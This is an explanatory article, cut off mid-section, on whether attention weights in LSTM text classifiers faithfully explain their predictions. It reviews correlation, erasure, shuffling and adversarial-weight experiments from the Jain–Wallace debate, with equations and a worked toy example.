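# Attention as an explanation in LSTM networks: faithfulness and the missing ground truth

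## What is attention in an LSTM, and what would make it an explanation?

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997, and in the 2010s it became a standard tool for classifying texts, translating them and answering questions about them. Many LSTM models contain an attention mechanism, which gives every word position in a text a weight between 0 and 1. The model uses these weights to take a weighted average of its information about the positions, and makes its prediction from that average.

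Attention weights are easy to display as a heatmap, with each word coloured by its weight. If a model rates a film review as negative and the darkest word is "waste", that word looks like the reason. Researchers in medicine and other fields soon published such heatmaps as insight into how their models worked. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the practice, and a dispute began over whether the weights reflect what a model relied on. Transformers, which use attention without the step-by-step memory, have since largely replaced LSTMs in leading language models, but the problem remains. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still calls the faithfulness of explanations an open validation problem.

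### From words to hidden states

An LSTM text model first looks up a vector for each word, its embedding. At position $t$ the network combines the embedding $x_t$ with two things left over from the previous position, the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and an internal memory called the cell state, $c_{t-1}$. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, write out the standard computation:

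$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\hat{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \hat{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ scales each entry of the old memory, so a gate entry near 0 erases the matching memory entry and one near 1 keeps it. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new candidate content $\hat{c}_t$ enters the memory, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state $h_t$. A text of $T$ words yields $T$ hidden states, one per word. In most of Mohankumar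 and colleagues' experiments, an embedding had 300 entries and a hidden state had 256.

Since $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$, it carries information from earlier words as well as the word at its own position, but not from later words. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) adds a second LSTM that runs from the last word to the first, and concatenates the two hidden states at each position. Each joined state can then depend on every word in the text. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) used a bidirectional network with a simpler gated unit in place of the LSTM. They described each joined state as holding information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words around its position.

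### From hidden states to a prediction

Earlier translation networks compressed the source sentence into one fixed-size vector, such as the last hidden state. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this vector was a bottleneck for long sentences, so they used attention to give their model access to all the hidden states. For models trained on English–French sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. They thus introduced attention to improve predictions, and its use as an explanation was a by-product.

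The mechanism begins with a score for each hidden state. Jain and Wallace tested the two common scoring formulas, additive attention and scaled dot-product attention:

$$\text{additive:}\quad s_t = v^{\top}\tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)$$
$$\text{scaled dot-product:}\quad s_t = \frac{h_t \cdot q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained parameters and $m$ is the number of entries in a hidden state. The query vector $q$ encodes the question in question answering, and in tasks that compare two sentences it encodes the sentence the model is not attending over. A classifier that receives a single text has no question or second sentence to encode, so Mohankumar and colleagues leave the query out. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, instead compare each transformed state with a trained vector, which they liken to a fixed query for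 the informative word.

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and sum to 1. The context vector $h_\alpha$ is the weighted sum of the hidden states, and the output layer computes the prediction from it. For a yes-or-no task:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(s_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

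With more than two classes, a softmax takes the place of $\sigma$ in the output layer.

Suppose a toy model processes the text "a dull film" and each of its hidden states has two entries. Its attention is additive without a query, $W_1$ leaves the state unchanged, and $v = (3, 1)$. If the hidden state for "dull" is (0.8, 0.4), its score is 3 · tanh(0.8) + tanh(0.4) = 2.37.

| Word | Hidden state | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
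|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.093 |
| dull | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.37 | 10.72 | 0.605 |
| film | (0.5, 0.3) | 1.68 | 5.35 | 0.302 |

The context vector is 0.093 · (0.1, 0.2) + 0.605 · (0.8, 0.4) + 0.302 · (0.5, 0.3) = (0.644, 0.351). If the output layer has $\theta = (-4, 1)$, its score is −4 · 0.644 + 0.351 = −2.225, and $\sigma(-2.225)$ is about 0.10. The model gives the text a 10% chance of being positive, so it classifies the text as negative. Scaled dot-product attention with the query (3, 1) would give the same states similar weights of 0.116, 0.592 and 0.292.

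### The step from a hidden state to a word

A heatmap of this text would show "dull" in the darkest colour, but the model multiplied 0.605 by the vector (0.8, 0.4), and the words no longer appear in the calculation once the LSTM has run. The heatmap treats a weight on the hidden state at position $t$ as a weight on the word at position $t$. The formulas above do not support that reading by themselves, because the hidden state at "dull" also carries information from neighbouring words. The thesis *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017) concedes in a footnote that the number of word representations behind one context representation is not known. Jain and Wallace stated the assumption that words with high weights are responsible for the output, and wrote that to their knowledge nobody had formally evaluated it.

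Researchers have read attention weights as explanations since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as a grid of English words against French words and used it to see which source positions were "more important" for each translated word. In one sentence, the weights moved backwards through "European Economic Area" as the model wrote the French phrase, which puts the noun first. A reader who knows some French can confirm that this pattern makes linguistic sense.

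In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) added attention to an LSTM that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their word-by-word version reached 83.5% accuracy, then the best result on its dataset. They read the weights as evidence of understanding. Given a premise with a pink coat and a yellow toy, the model put weight on "pink", the colour that mattered to the comparison, and little on "yellow". They also warned, though later users tended to leave this out, that the prediction need not depend on what the weights highlight, because the last hidden state reaches the output layer directly, alongside the attention-weighted sum. They picked the displayed examples by hand from ten random samples.

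Yang and colleagues were more confident. Their network, which again used simpler gated units than an LSTM, weighted the words in each sentence and then the sentences in the document. They called a word's weight its importance, although the weight applies to a hidden state that summarises the whole sentence around the word, and said that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. They supported this with heatmaps of Yelp reviews that highlighted "delicious" and "amazing", and with a quantitative check. The weight on "good" was mostly small in reviews with the lowest rating and grew as the rating rose, while "bad" showed the opposite trend. This is decent evidence that the weights vary sensibly with context, but they did not test whether the prediction would have changed without the word. *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age*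 (2017), which adapted the same network to news articles, also presented the weights as insight into the decision process and contrasted them with black-box methods.

In medicine, *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) predicted heart failure from the diagnoses, medications and procedures recorded at a patient's earlier visits. The study compared 3,884 patients who developed the condition with 28,903 who did not. RETAIN ranked patients about as well as an ordinary recurrent network. Its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.8705, against 0.8706 for the ordinary network. Choi and colleagues treated the visits with the largest weights as the ones that contributed to the prediction. For one patient, old codes for skin disease contributed little and recent codes for heart disease contributed much, "as expected". When they fed the model the same visits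 in reverse order, which put the heart problems in the distant past, the estimated risk fell from about 25% to 9%.

Jain and Wallace list RETAIN among the works that present attention as interpretable, but Choi and colleagues, who developed it, had already rejected standard attention over recurrent hidden states because the recurrence "hinders interpretation". They built each visit's vector as a linear function of the codes recorded at that visit alone, and used recurrent networks only to produce the weights. A weight on a visit's vector is therefore a weight on that visit's own content. Because a visit weight shows which visit was influential but not why, a separate set of weights acts on the entries of each vector. Multiplying out the terms gives a contribution for every code. However, this contribution formula treats the weights as fixed, although the recurrent networks computed them from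 the patient's other visits too, so it leaves out any effect a code has by changing the weights on other visits.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

All of these displays look convincing, but a convincing display can still be wrong about the model. Most later work uses the definitions that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

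Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented system that shows a heatmap next to each answer. The system highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking heatmaps, and they make better decisions as a result. The heatmaps are useful and often plausible, but they are entirely unfaithful because they have no connection to how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination potentially the worst case in legal settings, where a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believe that the attached explanation shows how the model reached it.

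An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If a classifier has learned to count exclamation marks, a heatmap that highlights them would be faithful, but few readers would accept them as a reason for calling a restaurant good. Mohankumar and colleagues found something similar on Yelp reviews, where 28.6% of their LSTM's attention fell on punctuation, which makes up 11.0% of the tokens (words and punctuation marks). This is evidence against the weights as plausible explanations, but it does not establish whether they are faithful, since a model may really use the hidden state at a full stop.

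The inspections by Rocktäschel and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues measured plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who could already tell how the model worked would not need an explanation.

To test faithfulness, researchers need a criterion they can compute. Mohankumar and colleagues call attention faithful if a higher weight implies a greater impact on the prediction. Jain and Wallace expect faithful weights to correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and they expect different weights to lead to different predictions. Researchers still dispute whether faithfulness requires either of these properties. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes all such criteria as proxies, each with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the decision process directly.

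### Measures of importance and distance

Gradient importance is the size of the derivative of the prediction with respect to one word's input, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word's representation. Jain and Wallace computed it with the attention weights held fixed, so their measure includes the word's influence through the hidden states but not its influence on the weights.

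Leave-one-out importance measures how far the prediction moves when one word is deleted and the whole model is run again. It requires no gradients, and the attention weights can change along with the rest of the computation. Jain and Wallace caution that neither measure is ground truth, though each has a clear meaning in terms of the model.

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, compares two rankings of the same words. It is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The attention weights in the toy example rank the words as dull, film, a. If leave-one-out importance ranked them as dull, a, film, the rankings would agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so τ would be (2 − 1)/3,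 or about 0.33.

Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart two predictions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}|\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

The toy model assigned "a dull film" probabilities of 0.10 for positive and 0.90 for negative. Suppose that without "dull" it assigns 0.60 and 0.40. The TVD is ½(|0.10 − 0.60| + |0.90 − 0.40|) = 0.50, which is also the leave-one-out importance of "dull". With two classes, the TVD always equals the size of the change in either class's probability.

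For attention distributions the literature uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $\bar{\alpha}$:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \text{KL}[p \,\|\, r] = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{r_t}$$

The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), when the two distributions put their weight on entirely different positions. Swapping the weights of "dull" and "film" in the example produces a JSD of only 0.05, even though the heatmap would then highlight a different word.

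### The recurring datasets

Most of the LSTM experiments use texts from the English-language collection that Jain and Wallace assembled. The lengths below are averages in tokens. The scores are for Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM on held-out texts, measured by F1 (a balance of precision and recall) for classification and SNLI, and by accuracy for question answering.

| Dataset | Task | Average length | BiLSTM score |
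|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Positive or negative sentence | 19 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 179 | 0.88 |
| AG News | World or business article | 36 | 0.96 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey post | 115 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | Whether a hospital discharge summary carries the diagnosis code for diabetes | 1,858 | 0.79 |
| Anemia | Acute or chronic anemia, from a discharge summary | 2,188 | 0.92 |
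| SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 14 | 0.78 |
| bAbI, tasks 1 / 2 / 3 | Question that needs one, two or three supporting facts from a short artificial story | 8 / 67 / 421 | 1.0 / 0.48 / 0.62 |
| CNN | Fill in the missing name in a statement about a news article | 761 | 0.64 |

The Diabetes and Anemia texts come from MIMIC-III, a database of electronic health records. The bAbI stories use a vocabulary of 40 words and contain sentences like "Sandra went to the garden", followed by a question about where Sandra is. The length of a text affects what an attention weight can mean. Evenly spread attention gives each position about 0.07 in an SNLI sentence, but less than 0.0005 in an Anemia summary.

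In *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) kept the original data splits and BiLSTM with additive attention but used only the six two-class tasks at the top of the table. Mohankumar and colleagues reused most of the original datasets and added Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews and question pairs from Quora. Their formulas describe a forward-only LSTM, so their figures for a given dataset come from a slightly different model.

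## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention ranks the words of a text in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They ran their trained BiLSTM on every test text and recorded the attention weights, then computed each word's gradient importance and leave-one-out importance. For each text, they calculated Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each of these two measures, and they averaged each correlation over the test set.

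### Holding attention fixed

The derivative of the output score with respect to the input $x_k$ of word $k$ has one sum for the word's effect through the hidden states and one for its effect through the attention weights:

$$\frac{\partial(\theta\cdot h_\alpha)}{\partial x_k} = \sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\frac{\partial(\theta\cdot h_t)}{\partial x_k} + \sum_{t}\frac{\partial\alpha_t}{\partial x_k}\,(\theta\cdot h_t)$$

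Because Jain and Wallace held attention fixed, their measure contains only the first sum. It estimates how much the output would change if a word changed slightly while the attention weights stayed as the heatmap shows them. This is a reasonable way to test a heatmap, but it leaves out part of the model's real response. A word that matters mainly because it draws weight away from other words would receive a low score. Leave-one-out importance includes this effect, and its correlations with attention were about as low as the gradient measure's, so holding attention fixed is unlikely to explain the low correlations.

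For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained an averaging model, which replaces the LSTM with a layer that transforms each word's embedding separately. Its hidden state $h_t$ depends only on word $t$, so the first sum has only one term, $\alpha_k\,\partial(\theta\cdot h_k)/\partial x_k$. The attention weight is a factor in this term, so the two rankings should agree fairly well because of this factor alone. In a BiLSTM, the sum runs over all the hidden states, and $\alpha_k$ is only one of the weights in it.

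The table gives the mean τ for each dataset. Where it has two or three values, they belong to the separate classes.

| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging model | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
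| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| SNLI | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 |
| bAbI 1 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI 3 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

If no words tie, a τ of 0.40 means that the two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The averaging model's 0.69 on SST corresponds to about 85%, and the BiLSTM's 0.08 on 20 Newsgroups to 54%. These τ values are means, and individual texts vary considerably around them, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on SST. On the two medical datasets the correlation was statistically significant for every text, but the summaries are about 2,000 tokens long, and at that length even a weak correlation is significant. Scaled dot-product attention gave broadly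 similar results.

Jain and Wallace concluded that attention in a BiLSTM agrees with the other measures only weakly and inconsistently. Wiegreffe and Pinter, their best-known critics, accepted both the correlation experiment and its set-up but objected to the experiments with alternative weights, according to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022).

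### Noise from unimportant words

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally. Most pairs in a long film review consist of two words that hardly matter, and their relative ranking may be close to arbitrary. Suppose a seven-word text has the attention weights 0.70, 0.10, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. Another measure gives the first two words the same scores but reverses the scores of the other five. The measures agree on which word matters most and by how much, yet τ is only 0.05 because 10 of the 21 pairs are in opposite orders. The Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores instead of their ranks, is 0.99.

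Kendall's τ can also overstate agreement. If the second measure swaps only the top two scores, giving the second word 0.70 and the first 0.10, τ is 0.90, even though the Pearson correlation is 0.02 and heatmaps of the two measures would highlight different words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem of noise from irrelevant words and gave two replies. First, this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance, but on every dataset except SNLI, these two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Their correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out importance, and about 0.25 higher than the correlation between attention and gradients. Second, the correlation between attention and leave-one-out importance was about 0.375 higher in the averaging model than in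 the BiLSTM, although the averaging model's texts contained just as many irrelevant words.

The replies make it hard to attribute all of the disagreement to noise, but a weaker form of the objection still stands. Gradients and leave-one-out importance both measure an input word's effect on the output, so they may well agree on the order of words whose effects are tiny. Attention weights could identify the most important words correctly and still not match that order among the rest. In the averaging model, the weight directly scales a word's effect, which would produce agreement among the unimportant words too. Jain and Wallace allowed that attention might agree with the other measures on only the top few words, and noted that deciding how many words to count would be difficult.

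### What a different statistic shows

Mohankumar and colleagues rejected Kendall's τ as often misleading, for the reason just given. Instead, they scaled each text's gradients to sum to 1 and computed the Pearson correlation between the gradients and the attention weights. For ordinary LSTMs, the mean correlation was 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found almost no agreement. It was much lower on some tasks that involve two texts: 0.19 on the Quora question pairs, 0.16 on bAbI 2 and 0.39 on bAbI 3.

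The correlations were lower with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. They were 0.62 on SST, 0.68 on IMDB and −0.06 on the Quora pairs. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between attention and gradients also differed between tasks. It was about 0.1 on SST and IMDB but 0.53 on bAbI 2, not far below its maximum of 0.69.

We should not attribute the whole difference to the choice of statistic. Mohankumar and colleagues used a forward-only LSTM and did not report Kendall's τ for it, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap comes from the encoder. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) trained a BiLSTM with the same attention as Jain and Wallace's and found no strong agreement in general between its weights and five newer attribution methods, including integrated gradients. They also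 report that Pearson's correlation gave results similar to Kendall's.

On sentiment and topic classification, how well attention weights agree with other measures of importance can depend on the statistic used. By Kendall's τ, the weights are a poor ranking of all the words in a text, but the Pearson correlations of Mohankumar and colleagues show that they tend to be large where the gradients are large. The Pearson figure is more relevant to people who glance at a heatmap, because they look for the few darkest words. On bAbI 2 the two statistics were nearly the same, with τ at 0.17 and the Pearson correlation at 0.16.

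Neither statistic comes with a threshold above which attention counts as an explanation, and Jain and Wallace concede that any such threshold is subjective. The comparison measures have not been validated either, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) documents how often such measures contradict one another. Neely and colleagues therefore want researchers to stop judging attention by rank correlation. Their earlier workshop paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), called this practice "agreement as evaluation" and listed several studies that had adopted it from Jain and Wallace. Neely and colleagues propose checking instead whether explanations match human intuition for the use at hand, but this would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

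### Erasing hidden states

Researchers can depend less on comparison measures by removing a hidden state from the model's calculation and observing the prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) did this in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, at about the same time as Jain and Wallace and independently of them. They tested whether attention weights rank the hidden states, the attention layer's direct inputs, by importance. This is an easier standard for attention to meet than ranking the words.

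Erasing a hidden state meant setting its attention weight to 0, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, and rerunning the output layer. Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero, giving the output layer a kind of input unlike any in its training.

In the toy model from the previous section, erasing the hidden state at "dull" leaves attention weights of 0.235 on "a" and 0.765 on "film". The context vector becomes (0.406, 0.277), and the probability of a positive label rises from 0.10 to 0.21. Deleting the word "dull" and rerunning the whole model raised the probability to 0.60. The results differ because the hidden state at "film" comes after "dull" and can still carry information about it when only the state at "dull" is erased. Erasure measures the importance of a hidden state, so an attention weight can agree with that measure without being a good guide to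 the importance of the word.

Serrano and Smith started from the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, which weights words and then sentences, and added flat models with a single attention layer over all the words. They built three versions of each design. One had a bidirectional recurrent encoder with gated recurrent units, which are simpler than LSTMs and which Yang and colleagues had also used. Another had a convolutional encoder that mixes only neighbouring positions, and the third had no encoder. They trained all six architectures on each of four datasets, for a total of 24 models. Yahoo Answers has ten topics, Amazon and Yelp each have five star ratings, and the version of IMDB they used has ten rating classes instead of two.

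#### One state at a time

The first test compared the effect of erasing the state with the highest weight with that of erasing another state at random. Erasing the highest-weighted state nearly always changed the output probabilities more. In the exceptions, the two weights tended to be close. But many effects were tiny, and even where the weights differed by 0.4, erasing the highest-weighted state often changed the output hardly more than erasing the random one.

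Serrano and Smith then counted how often erasing a state changed the predicted class. The figures below are percentages of test texts, summed from their four-way counts. They are for the hierarchical model with the recurrent encoder, where each erased state represents a sentence.

| Dataset | Erasing the top state flips the decision | Erasing a random state flips it | Neither flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
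| Yahoo Answers | 9.2 | 1.8 | 89.6 |
| IMDB (ten classes) | 14.4 | 3.6 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 10.3 | 5.4 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 10.4 | 3.4 | 87.7 |

Erasing the most heavily weighted state changed the decision about two to five times as often as erasing a random state, so the weights do contain information about importance. In most texts, however, erasing the most heavily weighted sentence did not change the decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models usually attend over ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that redundancy is part of the reason. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. The model could then be using the most heavily weighted sentence, even though erasing it would not change the decision.

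#### In ranked order until the decision flips

Erasing several states at once makes redundancy less of a problem. Serrano and Smith erased states from the top of a ranking downwards until the predicted class changed, and recorded the fraction removed. With a good ranking, this fraction should be small. Ideally they would have compared the states erased with the smallest set that changes the prediction, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text. They therefore compared attention with three other rankings: a random one, one based on the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one based on this gradient multiplied by the weight.

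Erasing in order of attention often flipped the decision sooner than erasing in random order. But in ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight usually did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

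The comparison somewhat favours the gradients. Gradients have a sign, so sorting them in descending order puts the states that most support the predicted class first, and those are the states to erase to change the prediction. An attention weight is positive whether its state supports the prediction or opposes it. Serrano and Smith recognise that their definition of importance is strict in this respect, and that influential states might push towards any of the classes. Their result shows that attention is not the best available ranking for flipping decisions, but it is weaker evidence that highly weighted states have little influence.

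A test in their appendix, which erased only the first state in each ranking, narrows the finding further. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the state with the highest attention flipped the decision more often than erasing the state with the highest gradient. The gradient ranking's overall advantage must therefore come from texts where several states had to be erased. This resembles the pattern in the correlations, where attention does better on the largest weights than on the order of the rest.

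The number of erasures needed to change a decision also depended on the encoder. In flat models with a recurrent encoder, the decision often changed only after most of the states had been erased, even though the texts were hundreds of words long and a softmax usually gives only a few words much weight. Convolutional models needed far fewer erasures, and models without an encoder needed fewer still. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked the states about as well as the gradients did, or better, which is consistent with the high correlations that Jain and Wallace found for their averaging model.

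None of the recurrent encoders in that study was an LSTM, but Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the ranked erasure on ordinary LSTMs, using only attention and random rankings. On several datasets they too had to erase a large fraction of the states before the decision flipped. In question answering, however, the LSTM tended to attend to the answer word in the passage, and erasing that state quickly changed the answer. Yet some of the lowest correlations they measured between attention and gradients were also on question-answering tasks. A model's attention can thus do well under erasure and poorly under correlation, so whether a researcher judges it faithful depends on which test they accept.

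### The case for saliency methods

If researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients, they could use the gradients instead. Bastings and Filippova (2020) develop this point in their position paper, *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They observe that most researchers in the dispute want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the implied user is a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. They argue that a developer with this goal has no compelling reason to prefer attention to input saliency methods, which are designed to score input words.

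The main argument for using saliency methods instead of attention is that they typically follow the calculation all the way from the word embeddings to the output. An attention weight describes only one point in the model, after the LSTM has already mixed the words. Ease of use is not a reason to prefer attention either, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

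Bastings and Filippova also separate sensitivity from saliency. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, or how strongly the output would respond to a change in the input. Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding $x_i$ estimates how much the word contributed as it stands:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n})\cdot x_i$$

Here $f_c$ is the output for class $c$. A model that computes $3x_1 + x_2$ is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, but if $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$, then $x_1$ contributes 0.3 to the output and $x_2$ contributes 2. Jain and Wallace's gradient measure already measures contribution, apart from its sign, because they took the derivative with respect to the word's entry in the vocabulary vector, which amounts to multiplying the gradient by the embedding.

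The same distinction helps explain Serrano and Smith's results. Their gradient ranking measures sensitivity to each attention weight, and their ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight measures saliency. The top state by gradient often did worse than the top state by attention. But the top state by the product flipped more decisions than the top state by attention in all 24 models, so attention was useful there as one factor in a saliency score. Bastings and Filippova can also cite work on machine translation, where attention heatmaps were first used and where Ding and colleagues found in 2019 that saliency methods align words better than attention does.

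The premise about the path is sound for an LSTM, but a method can cover the whole path and still be wrong. When a model is very confident, its output probability barely responds to small changes, so the gradient can be close to zero even for the word that decided the prediction. Integrated gradients address this problem but require the user to choose an empty input to start from. Methods that delete or blank out words create unnatural texts, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Bastings and Filippova mention these weaknesses, along with the deeper one that scores for single words cannot show how the words interact. Their argument gives a developer good reason to stop using attention weights as word scores, but it does not establish which saliency method to trust, and they decline to endorse one.

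Bibal and colleagues defend attention with two arguments. First, models already learn attention to improve performance, so it would be useful if the weights also explained predictions without an additional tool. Second, the dispute has led researchers to develop models whose attention explains more. The first argument is weak when the additional tool is a single backward pass. The second is a reason to continue the research, and it may matter if retraining can make attention match word importance more closely, but it gives developers no reason to rely on the attention of an ordinary LSTM today.

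Bastings and Filippova limit their claim to this one purpose. They consider attention's role inside a model worth studying, and they accept that the weights may help other users. As an example, they cite Strout and colleagues, who trained attention on human judgements and found that it helped people finish a task faster than ordinary attention did.

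## What follows if different attention weights give the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace ran two further experiments that need no second measure of importance. They changed a trained model's attention weights and checked whether its prediction changed. These are the experiments that Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute.

The main example is a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The BiLSTM gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with the most attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and led to the same prediction. Someone who saw only the second heatmap would think that "was" had determined the prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so highlighting the attended words is misleading.

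### Shuffling the weights

In the first experiment, Jain and Wallace ran the model on a text and stored its hidden states, attention weights and prediction. They then shuffled the weights randomly across positions, kept the hidden states fixed, and recomputed the context vector and the prediction. They measured the effect of the shuffle as the TVD between the old and new predictions. They did this 100 times per text and took the median TVD, which was 0.006 for the film review.

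The toy text "a dull film" has three attention weights, which can be arranged in six orders. The probability of a positive label is 0.10 in the original order and 0.13, 0.13, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.29 in the others. The toy model classifies the text as negative in all six, and the median change over the six orders is about 0.07, more than ten times the figure for the real review.

Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights and plotted the median change in prediction against the text's largest weight. If the words with the largest weights decide the prediction, shuffling should change it a lot when one weight is very large. For many such texts, the prediction hardly changed. The positive Diabetes summaries were the main exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that predictions were also hard to preserve under shuffling on CNN, the most open-ended task.

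Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, measured how much shuffling lowers the F1 score. They used BiLSTMs with additive attention and repeated the test with two and three LSTM layers on most of the datasets. The table gives F1 in per cent and the change in percentage points.

| Dataset | F1 with trained weights, one layer | Change, one layer | Change, two layers | Change, three layers |
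|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | −5.0 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| AG News | 95.9 | −3.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | −14.1 | −5.6 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | −13.4 | −3.8 | −1.4 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | −22.4 | not tested | not tested |

The one-layer results make it hard to claim that the weights do not matter. A loss of 13 points on IMDB means that shuffling reversed the decision on a substantial minority of reviews, even if the prediction for a typical review hardly changed. Losses tended to be larger on longer texts. But shuffling had almost no effect on the three-layer models, which classified the texts about as well as the one-layer models. Tutek and Šnajder call the multi-layer runs preliminary.

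### Searching for a contradictory heatmap

Shuffling tries arbitrary weights. In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for the weights that differ most from the model's own while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. The result is a per-instance adversary, because the search starts afresh for every text. If $\hat{\alpha}$ stands for the model's own weights, the search looks for $k$ alternatives $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ that maximise

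$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

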